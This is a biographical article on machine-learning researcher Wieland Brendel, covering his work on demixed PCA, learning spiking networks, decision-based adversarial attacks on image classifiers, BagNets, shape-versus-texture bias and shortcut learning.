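# Wieland Brendel: from computational neuroscience to robust machine learning in Tübingen

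## Physics in Regensburg and a doctorate with Christian Machens, to 2014

Wieland Brendel is a German machine learning researcher who leads the Robust Machine Learning group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. He is also a fellow of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, an artificial intelligence research institute. He studied physics, earned a doctorate in computational neuroscience (the mathematical modelling of brains and brain data), and then moved into machine learning in Matthias Bethge's lab at the University of Tübingen.

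Several terms recur throughout his work. An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds them up and passes the result on to other units. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the network's answers are mostly right. The network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces across the units. Neuroscientists use the same word for the pattern of activity across neurons in a brain.

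Much of Brendel's later work concerns image classifiers, neural networks that name the object in a photograph. For years researchers trained and compared them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier with a high ImageNet score may still lack robustness, the ability to keep working when inputs are disturbed or differ from the training data. For example, it may recognise a dog in a clear photograph but not the same dog in fog. It may also fail on adversarial examples, images that someone has deliberately changed slightly, often invisibly to people, to make the model get them wrong.

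### Regensburg, Paris and Lisbon

Brendel received his diploma in physics from the University of Regensburg in 2010 and his doctorate from the École normale supérieure in Paris in 2014, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. Before the diploma he had co-written at least one physics paper, *Instanton constituents and fermionic zero modes in twisted CP(n) models* (Brendel, Bruckmann and colleagues, 2009), on instantons, which are localised solutions of the equations of a quantum field theory. He and his colleagues showed that an instanton of charge k in these models generally splits into k(n + 1) separate constituents with fractional charges, and their computer simulations agreed with the calculation. Brendel's address on the paper is the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, so not all of his early physics took place in Regensburg.

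Brendel did his doctorate with Christian Machens, a theoretical neuroscientist who taught at the École normale supérieure in Paris from 2007 and left in the summer of 2011 for the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon. Because of that move, Brendel's papers from these years list addresses in both cities. Machens's entry in Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese database of researchers' CVs, lists a doctorate that he co-supervised at the École normale supérieure between September 2010 and 29 October 2014, titled "On the Demixing and Self-organized Formation of Neural Population Responses". The entry does not name the student, but this is almost certainly Brendel's thesis, since the school and dates fit him and the two halves of the title match the two lines of research he published with Machens.

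### Demixing the activity of many neurons

The first line of research began with a practical difficulty in interpreting brain recordings. Ranulfo Romo, a neurophysiologist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, had recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys during a memory task. A monkey felt two vibrations on its fingertip, three seconds apart, and pressed a button to report which had the higher frequency. The firing of many neurons depended on both the first frequency and the monkey's decision, in ways that differed from neuron to neuron. Because of this property, called mixed selectivity, researchers cannot work out what a brain area represents by examining its neurons one at a time.

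Two imaginary neurons are enough to show the problem. The stimulus s and the decision d are each 0 or 1. Neuron A fires at 10 + 10s + 4d spikes per second, and neuron B fires at 10 + 4s + 10d.

| s | d | A | B | A + B | 10A − 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 0 | 1 | 14 | 20 | 34 | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 14 | 34 | 144 |
| 1 | 1 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 144 |

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to summarise such data, finds the weighted sums of firing rates that vary most across the recording. Here the first is A + B, up to scale. It captures 84% of the variance, but a value of 34 can come from either the stimulus or the decision. The second component, A − B, also mixes the two. PCA uses only the firing rates, not s and d, so it does not necessarily separate them. Other weighted sums do. For example, 10A − 4B is 60 when s = 0 and 144 when s = 1, whatever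 d is, because the two contributions of d cancel. Similarly, 10B − 4A depends only on the decision.

Demixed principal component analysis (dPCA) is a method for finding such sums in recordings of hundreds of neurons. In *Demixed Principal Component Analysis* (2011), Brendel, Romo and Machens first split the data by averaging. Averaging over all stimuli and decisions leaves only what changes with time, averaging over times and decisions leaves only what changes with the stimulus, and so on for every combination of time, stimulus and decision. After suitable subtractions, these parts are uncorrelated and add up to the original data. The variance along any axis (any choice of weights) is therefore the sum of separate shares, one for each combination of task variables.

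Write x for the list of standard deviations that the different combinations contribute along one axis. PCA maximises ‖x‖₂², the total variance, regardless of its origin. The 2011 method instead maximises

L = ‖x‖₂² · (‖x‖₂ / ‖x‖₁)^λ

where ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares, ‖x‖₁ is the plain sum, and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. If all the variance comes from one source, the fraction equals 1 and costs nothing. If two sources contribute equally, it falls to about 0.71. In the example, with weights scaled to length one, the A + B axis has a variance of 49 and the pure stimulus axis about 15. At λ = 1 the mixed axis still wins, with a score of about 35. At λ = 4 its score drops to about 12 and the pure axis comes out ahead.

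The authors then recast the idea as a probabilistic model, partly because such models cope with missing data and can include prior knowledge. The recorded activity y is a sum of hidden variables plus noise:

y = Σᵩ W zᵩ + ε

Here φ runs over the combinations of task variables, zᵩ is the part of the hidden variables that depends on combination φ, W holds the weights that link hidden variables to neurons, and ε is random noise of equal size in every neuron. The model enforces demixing by allowing each hidden variable to draw its variance from only one φ. Brendel and his co-authors concede that this constraint is "rather arbitrary" but found that it works well. They fitted the model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden variables and refitting the weights until neither changes much.

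In recordings from 842 of Romo's neurons, fourteen dPCA components captured 90% of the variance, almost as much as the 91.7% captured by ordinary PCA. The dPCA components fell into separate groups for time, stimulus and decision. A cruder approach, which ran PCA on each averaged part and combined the results, captured 84.6% and lost most of the decision signal.

Five years later the group replaced most of the mathematics. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) dropped the requirement that all axes be perpendicular, which Machens had earlier defended. In the two-neuron example, the pure stimulus axis has weights (10, −4). The only axis perpendicular to it has weights (4, 10) and gives 140 + 80s + 116d, which is mixed again, so no perpendicular pair can demix both variables.

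The new version uses two sets of weights for each task variable. A decoder D compresses the activity into a few components, and a separate encoder F expands them again. For each combination φ the method minimises

Lᵩ = ‖Xᵩ − FᵩDᵩX‖²

where X is the full data and Xᵩ is the averaged part that belongs to φ. The target is the averaged part, so any variance that leaks in from other variables, or from noise, counts as error. For the stimulus in the example the decoder is proportional to (10, −4), which cancels the decision, while the encoder is proportional to (10, 4), the proportions in which the two neurons respond to the stimulus. The solution comes from a formula. An ordinary regression predicts Xᵩ from X, PCA of the predictions gives the encoder, and the decoder follows from the two. There is no search that could get stuck in a poor solution, though the authors do add a penalty against overfitting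 and set its strength by cross-validation.

Kobak and colleagues applied the method to four existing datasets, with these results:

| Task | Recordings | What dPCA showed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two vibrations | 832 neurons, prefrontal cortex, two monkeys | The trace of the first frequency lasts through the delay, but its pattern across neurons rotates |
| Comparing two locations | 956 neurons, prefrontal cortex, two monkeys | Clear decision components, absent from recordings made before the monkeys learned the task |
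| Telling odours apart | 437 neurons, orbitofrontal cortex, five rats | Strong reward components, active even before the reward could arrive |
| Judging odour mixtures | 214 neurons, orbitofrontal cortex, three rats | One component follows the rat's expected confidence in its choice |

Most of this was already known from the original studies, and the paper presents the agreement as a check on the method. Comparing the four datasets also showed that between 65% and 90% of the signal variance in each was unrelated to stimulus or decision and followed the course of the trial. Researchers had usually not plotted that part. The neurons did not fall into specialised groups either. A clustering algorithm found a single cluster in every dataset, with each component spread across the whole population. Most axes were close to perpendicular anyway, but 38 of the 277 pairs that belonged to different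 variables were clearly not. The old method, run on the same data, captured a similar amount of variance but demixed less well and missed some weak components.

The main limit of dPCA is that it can only form weighted sums of neural activity, and sometimes no weighted sum separates the task variables. If neurons A and B both fired at 10 + 7s + 7d, every combination of them would carry stimulus and decision equally. Curved relationships also make demixing harder. In a later review, *Decoding and encoding (de)mixed population responses*, Keemink and Machens (2019) concluded that responses are easier to demix when the task variables map smoothly onto a flat surface in the space of neural activity.

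The method also separates only variables that the experimenter has already labelled. In the location task, the position of the second stimulus followed from the first position and the match decision, so dPCA classed it as an "interaction", although it was really a stimulus signal. The task variables must take discrete values, and every combination of them has to occur in the data. In these datasets, satisfactory results required at least about 100 neurons. None of the four recordings had captured all its neurons at once, so the researchers had to assemble artificial trials from separate sessions. Brendel's later research on artificial networks takes up the harder case, where the underlying factors are hidden.

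### A spiking network that learns its own code

The second half of the thesis title, "self-organised formation", seems to refer to work with Machens and Sophie Denève, a theorist at the École normale supérieure. dPCA takes a population's responses as given, whereas this work concerns how a network could come to produce good ones. ML Anthology's publication list, *Brendel, Wieland*, includes a first paper from 2014, "Unsupervised Learning of an Efficient Short-Term Memory Network", by Pietro Vertechi, Brendel and Machens. It concerns rate networks, whose units have smoothly varying activity levels.

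Real neurons communicate in spikes, brief all-or-nothing pulses, and the spiking version took longer to appear. *Learning to represent signals spike by spike* (Brendel, Bourdoukan and colleagues, 2020) was published long after Brendel had moved to Tübingen, but most of the work seems to be older. A preprint with the same title (Brendel, Bourdoukan and colleagues, 2017) already contained essentially the same learning rules. Brendel, Ralph Bourdoukan and Vertechi share first authorship of the preprint, which lists Lisbon and Paris before Tübingen among Brendel's addresses.

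The network receives several time-varying signals xⱼ and has to encode them in spikes. An observer reconstructs each signal as a weighted sum of the smoothed spike trains rₖ:

x̂ⱼ = Σₖ Dⱼₖ rₖ

A good code keeps the reconstruction error small and uses few spikes, so the network should minimise the average of Σⱼ(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² + C(r), where C(r) penalises firing. This is difficult because a synapse, the connection between two neurons, is affected only by what happens in those two neurons, whereas the error depends on the entire network.

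Machens and Denève had found a way around this in earlier networks whose connections they designed by hand. Let F be the weights from the signals to the neurons, and Ω the weights among the neurons. If Ω = −FD, the voltage of neuron i becomes

Vᵢ = Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)

and so measures a share of the network's coding error. Suppose there is one signal and a group of identical neurons with F = 1, D = 0.1 and a firing threshold of 0.05. When the reconstruction falls 0.05 short of the signal, one neuron reaches threshold and fires. Its spike raises the reconstruction by 0.1, the error flips to −0.05, and inhibition lowers the voltage of all the other neurons by the same 0.1. None of them repeats the message.

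Brendel and colleagues added a way to learn these connections from scratch. Each time neuron k fires, the weight Ωᵢₖ changes in proportion to −(2Vᵢ + Ωᵢₖ), where Vᵢ is the receiving neuron's voltage just before the spike. Both quantities are available at the synapse. In the toy network that voltage is 0.05, so the weight stops changing at −0.1, which equals −FD. A weight of −0.06 would be too weak, so the rule would make it more negative. In effect, each neuron learns to balance the excitation it receives with equally strong inhibition.

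A second, slower rule adjusts the input weights Fᵢⱼ. Whenever neuron i fires, Fᵢⱼ changes in proportion to xⱼ − αFᵢⱼ, where α is a positive constant, so the weights move towards the signals that make the neuron fire. Neurons compete because inhibition stops a neuron from firing when another has just transmitted the same information. This competition spreads out their weights until they cover all the signals evenly.

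Brendel and his coauthors show that Ω = −FD is a resting point of the first rule and prove that the learning rules converge from any starting weights, as long as the network's initial activity is stable enough. For uncorrelated signals, the input weights come to equal the best decoding weights. The proof is the paper's main advance, because earlier learning rules for spiking networks mostly relied on heuristics or approximations.

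In simulations, a network of 100 neurons, each firing only about four times a second, learned to represent speech split into 25 frequency channels with high precision. After learning, the spike trains looked random, much like those in the cortex, even though the code was precise. Tiny fluctuations determine which of several similar neurons fires first, but this barely affects the reconstruction. On this account, the apparent noise of cortical neurons is a by-product of an efficient code. The explanation is attractive, but the resemblance to the cortex is weak evidence for it because other models also produce irregular firing.

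The authors proposed a sharper test. If some neurons die, plasticity in the connections among the survivors should restore most of the code's efficiency, while plasticity in the input weights alone should reduce it further. They simulated this experiment and judged it feasible in animals, but did not carry it out.

The network still only encodes signals and does not compute anything further with them. The basic derivation assumes that spikes take effect instantly and that the same neuron can excite some cells and inhibit others, which real neurons generally do not do. Using separate excitatory and inhibitory populations removed the second assumption. In simulations, realistic delays did little harm, but longer ones degraded the code. Connections between excitatory neurons also followed a timing rule opposite to the classic one from experiments.

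The guarantee is also limited, because the network becomes efficient only for the signals it has experienced. When the speech network received an artificial sound, it fired heavily and reconstructed the sound poorly until it was retrained. Signal-processing researchers want a stronger guarantee, and *Robust online reconstruction of continuous-time signals from a lean spike train ensemble* (2024) criticizes spike codes built on recurrent networks for their complex training and for not guaranteeing reconstruction across a general class of signals. Machens continued to work on spiking networks in Lisbon, publishing a paper on the geometry of their robustness in 2022.

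## Postdoctoral work in Matthias Bethge's lab, to 2019

After finishing his doctorate in 2014, Brendel became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Tübingen with Matthias Bethge, a professor of computational neuroscience and machine learning. The exact date is uncertain, but their first joint paper listed on ML Anthology appeared in 2017, so he probably arrived in 2015 or 2016.

Brendel wrote that first paper, "What Does It Take to Generate Natural Textures?", with Ivan Ustyuzhaninov, Leon Gatys and Bethge. It continued the lab's existing line of research. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) had used an image classifier to generate new samples of a texture. Their method measures how strongly each pair of the classifier's features occurs together across a picture, ignoring where they occur, and then adjusts random noise until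 it has the same statistics. Gatys and colleagues later developed this into style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another.

In 2018 Brendel became a principal investigator and team lead at the Tübingen AI Center, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. Bethge directs the centre, which the University of Tübingen runs jointly with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems as part of Germany's AI strategy, according to his lab's page for *Learning from brains how to regularize machines*. Brendel's papers from these years acknowledge support from the Carl Zeiss Foundation, the US intelligence research agency IARPA and the German Research Foundation's "Robust Vision" programme in Tübingen. He is still involved in that programme, and the university's *CRC 1233 “Robust Vision”* page lists him as a project leader in its third funding period.

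### The Boundary Attack

Brendel's first work on robustness was about how to measure it. To test a classifier, researchers usually use its gradient to search for adversarial examples, since the gradient shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error fastest. In gradient masking, a defence blocks this search by making the gradient useless, without making the model more robust. In 2017 Brendel and Bethge published a comment on one such case, a "biologically inspired" defence whose units saturated, making the gradients vanish.

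Defensive distillation, a well-known defence of the time, had the same flaw. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. Defensive distillation divides the scores by a "temperature" T during training but not during use. Suppose T is 20 and the two leading scores are 60 and 20. In training they become 3 and 1, which gives probabilities of about 88% and 12%. In use they stay at 60 and 20, and the second probability drops to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Small changes to the image then have almost no effect on the probabilities, so the gradient is practically zero. The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but it recovered almost completely once attackers used the raw scores instead.

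Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a test that needs neither gradients nor scores, only the model's final answer. Jonas Rauber shared first authorship with Brendel, and the three also built Foolbox, a free software toolbox of attacks. Their Boundary Attack works as follows:

1. Start from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise. To obtain one particular wrong answer, start from a real image of that class.
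2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image.
3. Take a smaller step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the model still gets it wrong. Otherwise go back and try another direction.

The attack moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers as it approaches the original. It adjusts the size of its sideways steps so that about half of them stay on the wrong side, and it stops when its steps towards the original are close to zero.

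On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the Boundary Attack's median squared change per pixel was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. Two strong gradient-based attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, reached 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the Boundary Attack did about as well with far less information. But it needed about 1.2 million model calls per image, whereas DeepFool needed 7 calls and 37 gradient computations. An attacker who only wants a change too small to notice can stop much earlier.

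The Boundary Attack succeeded against defensive distillation, where a simple gradient attack failed. On handwritten digits, it needed barely larger changes than for an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the squared change roughly doubled but remained tiny. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial services from the company Clarifai that recognised brands and celebrities. Most of those examples needed much larger changes, and some had slightly visible noise.

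*A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) classifies the Boundary Attack as a random-walk method and lists several later decision-based attacks that work differently. Brendel returned to testing defences in a 2020 study of attacks tailored to each defence.

### A classifier that draws digits

The Boundary Attack soon helped expose a weakness in the best defence then available. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) had used adversarial training, which means training networks on adversarial examples. Their best model for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Those attacks could change every pixel, but each only by a limited amount.

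In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested the same model with other kinds of change. Lukas Schott and Rauber were joint first authors, and Bethge and Brendel supervised. The Boundary Attack fooled the model with changes of median size 1.4, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The original evaluation had reported more than 5. An ordinary network failed at 1.1.

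The group tried a different design, which they called analysis by synthesis (ABS). An ordinary classifier goes directly from image to label. ABS has a separate generator for each of the ten digits, trained only on examples of that digit, which draws an image from a short code z. To classify an image x, the model searches for the code with which each generator can best reproduce it, and scores each digit y by

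score(y) = max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − D(z) ]

Here G_y(z) is the drawing, σ sets how strongly mismatches count, and D(z) penalizes unusual codes. Apart from small adjustments, the model chooses the digit with the best score. The search tries 8,000 random codes per digit and refines the best one.

In this design, an attacker who moves the image by a distance ε changes its distance from any drawing by at most ε, so the scores can only shift gradually. This guarantees a safe distance for each image, 0.69 on average, provided that the search finds the best code. The table gives the median size of the smallest change that fooled each model. "Binary ABS" first turns every pixel black or white.

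| | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean digits | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall size of change | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Number of pixels changed | 9 | 4 | 22 | 36 |

Neither version of ABS was best on every measure. Plain ABS kept only 8% accuracy when attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Binary ABS did much better, but partly because MNIST's pixels are nearly all black or white. An ordinary network that also converted pixels to black or white reached 0.34, as good as adversarial training. More encouragingly, many of the adversarial examples for ABS looked to people like something between two digits, so the model's mistakes made sense.

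Schott and colleagues acknowledged that the design makes gradients hard to compute, which might have made the model look more robust than it was, and they built a special attack to compensate. The larger problem was scale. Using one generator per class takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, and a preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The model showed that a different kind of classifier could be more robust on a toy problem, but it was not a practical defence for photographs.

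### Recognising objects from small patches

Two papers at the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, examined what information image classifiers use. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters at every position in an image and was the standard type of image classifier at the time.

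Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters, so each final feature depends on a patch of only 9 × 9, 17 × 17 or 33 × 33 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. The network computes the evidence for every class in each patch and averages it over all the patches. Five separate wheels would therefore count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle.

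BagNets nevertheless did well on ImageNet. With 33-pixel patches, the correct label was among the network's top five guesses for 87.6% of images. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, which matched the performance of AlexNet, the network that had started the deep learning boom in 2012. Because a BagNet adds up the evidence from each patch, researchers can also see which patches led to a decision. The BagNets often identified the tench, a fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

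The result proves that local features are enough for a high ImageNet score, but not that ordinary networks work in the same way. The evidence for that was strongest for VGG-16, an older network. Scrambling images with the lab's texture method reduced its accuracy only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognise. Another test covered several patches of an image separately and then all together. In a BagNet, the losses of evidence from covering each patch add up to the loss from covering them all. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper and more accurate networks. The scrambling method did not work on those networks at all.

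The patches that mattered to BagNets also mattered to the deeper networks, but that is weaker evidence, because a fish's eye may be informative to any classifier, including one that also uses the outline. ResNet-50 also makes clearly fewer errors than the best BagNet, so it must extract something more from the image. The findings support the paper's cautious conclusion that ordinary networks partly follow a similar strategy, but not the stronger claim that they work the same way as BagNets.

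### Shape against texture

The second ICLR paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), compared networks directly with people. It used style transfer to make images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Robert Geirhos was the first author, and Bethge, Brendel and Felix Wichmann, a vision researcher in Tübingen, shared senior authorship.

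The whole study comprised nine experiments with 97 observers and 48,560 trials. In the main one, ten people each saw 1,280 conflicting images in brief flashes and chose among 16 categories. The authors counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and defined shape bias as

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
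| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

To see whether the bias came from the network's design or its training, the team repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify objects. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but 10.0% on this stylised version. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images scored 79.0% on them, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture could therefore use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet did little to encourage this. The team called reliance on texture a possible "shortcut", an idea that Geirhos, Brendel and others expanded in 2020.

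Networks trained on stylised images were also more robust to most kinds of noise and distortion, though not to blur. A network trained on both versions and then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs scored slightly higher on ImageNet than the standard network, with 76.7% of first guesses correct against 76.1%. The paper attributed these gains to the stronger shape bias.

That explanation has not held up well. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues trained networks on edge maps, which are line drawings derived from the training photographs. This also increased shape bias but did not consistently improve robustness. The benefit of stylised images therefore seems to come mainly from the variety they add to the training data, with shape bias as a by-product.

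Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also disputed the claim of a texture bias. Their paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the experiments with conflicting images. The "texture" often contained pieces of the other object's outline. It also covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

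Other work supports the first two objections. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which the supposed texture contained outlines. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the background texture and left the object's silhouette intact. This raised the shape-bias scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images would have. The score therefore depends heavily on how the images are made.

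Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They shuffled images as 3 × 3 tiles to disrupt global shape and as 6 × 6 tiles to disrupt local shape, and smoothed surfaces to suppress texture. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written names instead of icons. The table gives the share of normal accuracy that remained. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and CLIP is a model trained on images with captions.

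| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy by far the most, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that the older networks depend on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. But their results still support part of the original finding, that the standard ResNet-50 depends more on texture than people do. Without texture, the network lost a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost only 2%.

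Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted texture with the shape of the whole object, and explicitly allowed a texture to contain small shapes, such as the bottles in a picture full of bottles. Burgert and colleagues count such structure as local shape. Their small tiles are about 37 pixels wide, close to the patch size of the largest BagNet, so heavy reliance on structure at that scale fits the BagNet results well.

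The new test has its own weaknesses. Shuffling creates artificial edges, smoothing leaves some texture, and the test mostly uses images that a standard ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Some modern training methods also resemble the test's distortions, which could inflate the newer models' scores. The most defensible interpretation is that older ImageNet networks relied more on small-scale structure than people do, and that "texture bias" was too narrow a name for it.

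Training strongly affects the results of both kinds of test. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, attributed the bias mainly to training objectives and image augmentation (random changes to the training images), and less to architecture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still found a preference for texture in standard networks on conflicting images, but a marked shift towards shape in networks that also learned from language. CLIP's results in the removal test are consistent with this. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on the development of human sight also shifts networks towards shape, but it relies on the disputed shape-bias score.

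Brendel and Wichmann have since co-authored *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simpler way to make networks behave more like people. A classifier based on the image generator Imagen had made mistakes on many of the same images as people because a resizing step blurred its input. Blurring the test images made most ordinary classifiers' mistakes more human-like too, without retraining.

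### Learning from the mouse brain

A third project compared networks with brains rather than with behaviour, and brought Brendel back to recordings from large groups of neurons, the kind of data for which he had helped develop dPCA. For *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) worked with Andreas Tolias's group at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas. They showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of visual processing.

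The team did not try to copy individual neurons. For each pair of images i and j they calculated how similar the mouse's responses were, on a scale from −1 to 1, and gave reliable neurons more weight. Since most images appeared only once and single responses are noisy, they first trained a model to predict each neuron's response and used its predictions instead. They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images and match the mouse's similarities at the same time, by minimising

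L = L_task + α [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

The first term measures classification errors, S is the similarity of a pair of images, and α sets the weight of the brain data. The function arctanh stretches the scale near −1 and 1.

Under the strongest random noise, the brain-trained network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary one. Its gains against adversarial examples were much smaller. The median change per pixel needed to fool it rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034, while adversarial training reached 0.029. A control with randomly shuffled similarities reached 0.0030, so more than half of that gain did not depend on the mouse's actual responses. Training on the raw recordings did not give the same protection against noise, so the prediction model was essential.

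Li and colleagues did not know which properties of the brain data helped. The data may have helped by making networks rely more on coarse patterns and less on fine detail. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) found the same tendency in networks trained to match similarities computed directly from pixels. These networks behaved comparably to brain-trained ones, although their training used no brain recordings. But the reliance on coarse patterns may not explain the resistance to adversarial examples, since *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) treats the two as separable in networks trained with brain data.

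## The Emmy Noether group, 2020 to 2022

Brendel became head of his own research group in Tübingen with funding from the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of research. German academics traditionally qualify for a professorship through the habilitation, a further qualification after the doctorate. The DFG's *Emmy Noether Programme* lets early-career researchers qualify instead by leading an independent group for six years. Under the DFG's *Guidelines Emmy Noether Programme* (2021), they can request funding for their own salary, staff and equipment. The standard contract also allows them to teach and supervise doctoral students, and gives them a legal standing close to that of a junior professor. The DFG first approves three years and adds the other three after a positive evaluation.

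Brendel's biography dates the group to 2020, for example in *Wieland Brendel new research group leader*, an announcement from the regional AI research network Cyber Valley. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, however, lists the fellowship under 1 May 2021, and the DFG's record gives 2021 as the start of the project. The DFG probably approved the group in 2020 and began funding it the following year. The DFG still lists the project as current, which fits a six-year term from 2021.

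In *Strong response consistency for more robust, disentangled and generalizable machine vision*, the DFG's public summary of the project, Brendel named four problems with neural networks. Small disturbances make them fail. Their representations do not match concepts that people understand, and do not transfer well to new tasks without more training on labelled data. Researchers also have little theory of what networks represent, which makes the other problems harder to solve. Brendel proposed four "consistency conditions" that a network's representations of images should meet, as a basis for learning without labels. The summary does not state the conditions, but the name suggests rules for how a network's responses to related images should fit together.

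A second grant came from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, which recommended $590,000 over three years for Brendel's early-career research on robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support for Brendel, so the grant probably dates from 2021 at the latest. Open Philanthropy placed the grant in its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. It gave almost the same reason for grants of $300,000 to Matthias Hein, another Tübingen professor, and $575,000 to Bethge. In his summary for the DFG, Brendel mentioned reliability and explainability but not the risks of advanced AI. His stated aim was to narrow the gap between human and machine vision.

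### Shortcut learning

On its website, the Brendel Lab traces the weaknesses of neural networks to one core cause, shortcut learning. Brendel had helped to set out this diagnosis with colleagues from Tübingen and Toronto in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020). The article defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the usual test data but fails in harder conditions, where the intended rule would still work.

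They illustrated the definition by training a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the shapes changed places, because it had learned their locations. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training data showed that shape was the intended rule.

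A classifier for pneumonia made the same kind of error with real X-ray scans. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones, because it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the image. Recognising the hospital helps predict pneumonia when rates differ between hospitals. If, hypothetically, 80 of 100 patients at hospital A had pneumonia but only 10 of 100 at hospital B, labelling everyone at A ill and everyone at B healthy would be right for 170 of the 200 patients, or 85%, without any information about their lungs.

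Another example was an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men because it had learned from past human decisions. Removing applicants' names did not help, since the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

Ordinary benchmarks miss such failures because their test data come from the same source as the training data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommended routinely testing models on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data. A good test should make this difference clear, have a well-defined intended solution, and be hard enough that most current models struggle. They also advised researchers to try a model that cannot use the intended features. If it still scores well, as Brendel's BagNets did on ImageNet, the benchmark is weak evidence for the ability it is supposed to measure.

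The word "intended" is open to a serious objection. Some patterns too fine for people to see do predict what is in a photograph, and it is not obvious why a network would be wrong to use them. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They answer that people often have clear expectations, but add that human judgement is not always the right target, for example in medicine. This answer works well for the pneumonia classifier, which has to be useful in new hospitals. It works less well for object recognition in general, because even researchers disagree about which features people use, as in the dispute over texture bias.

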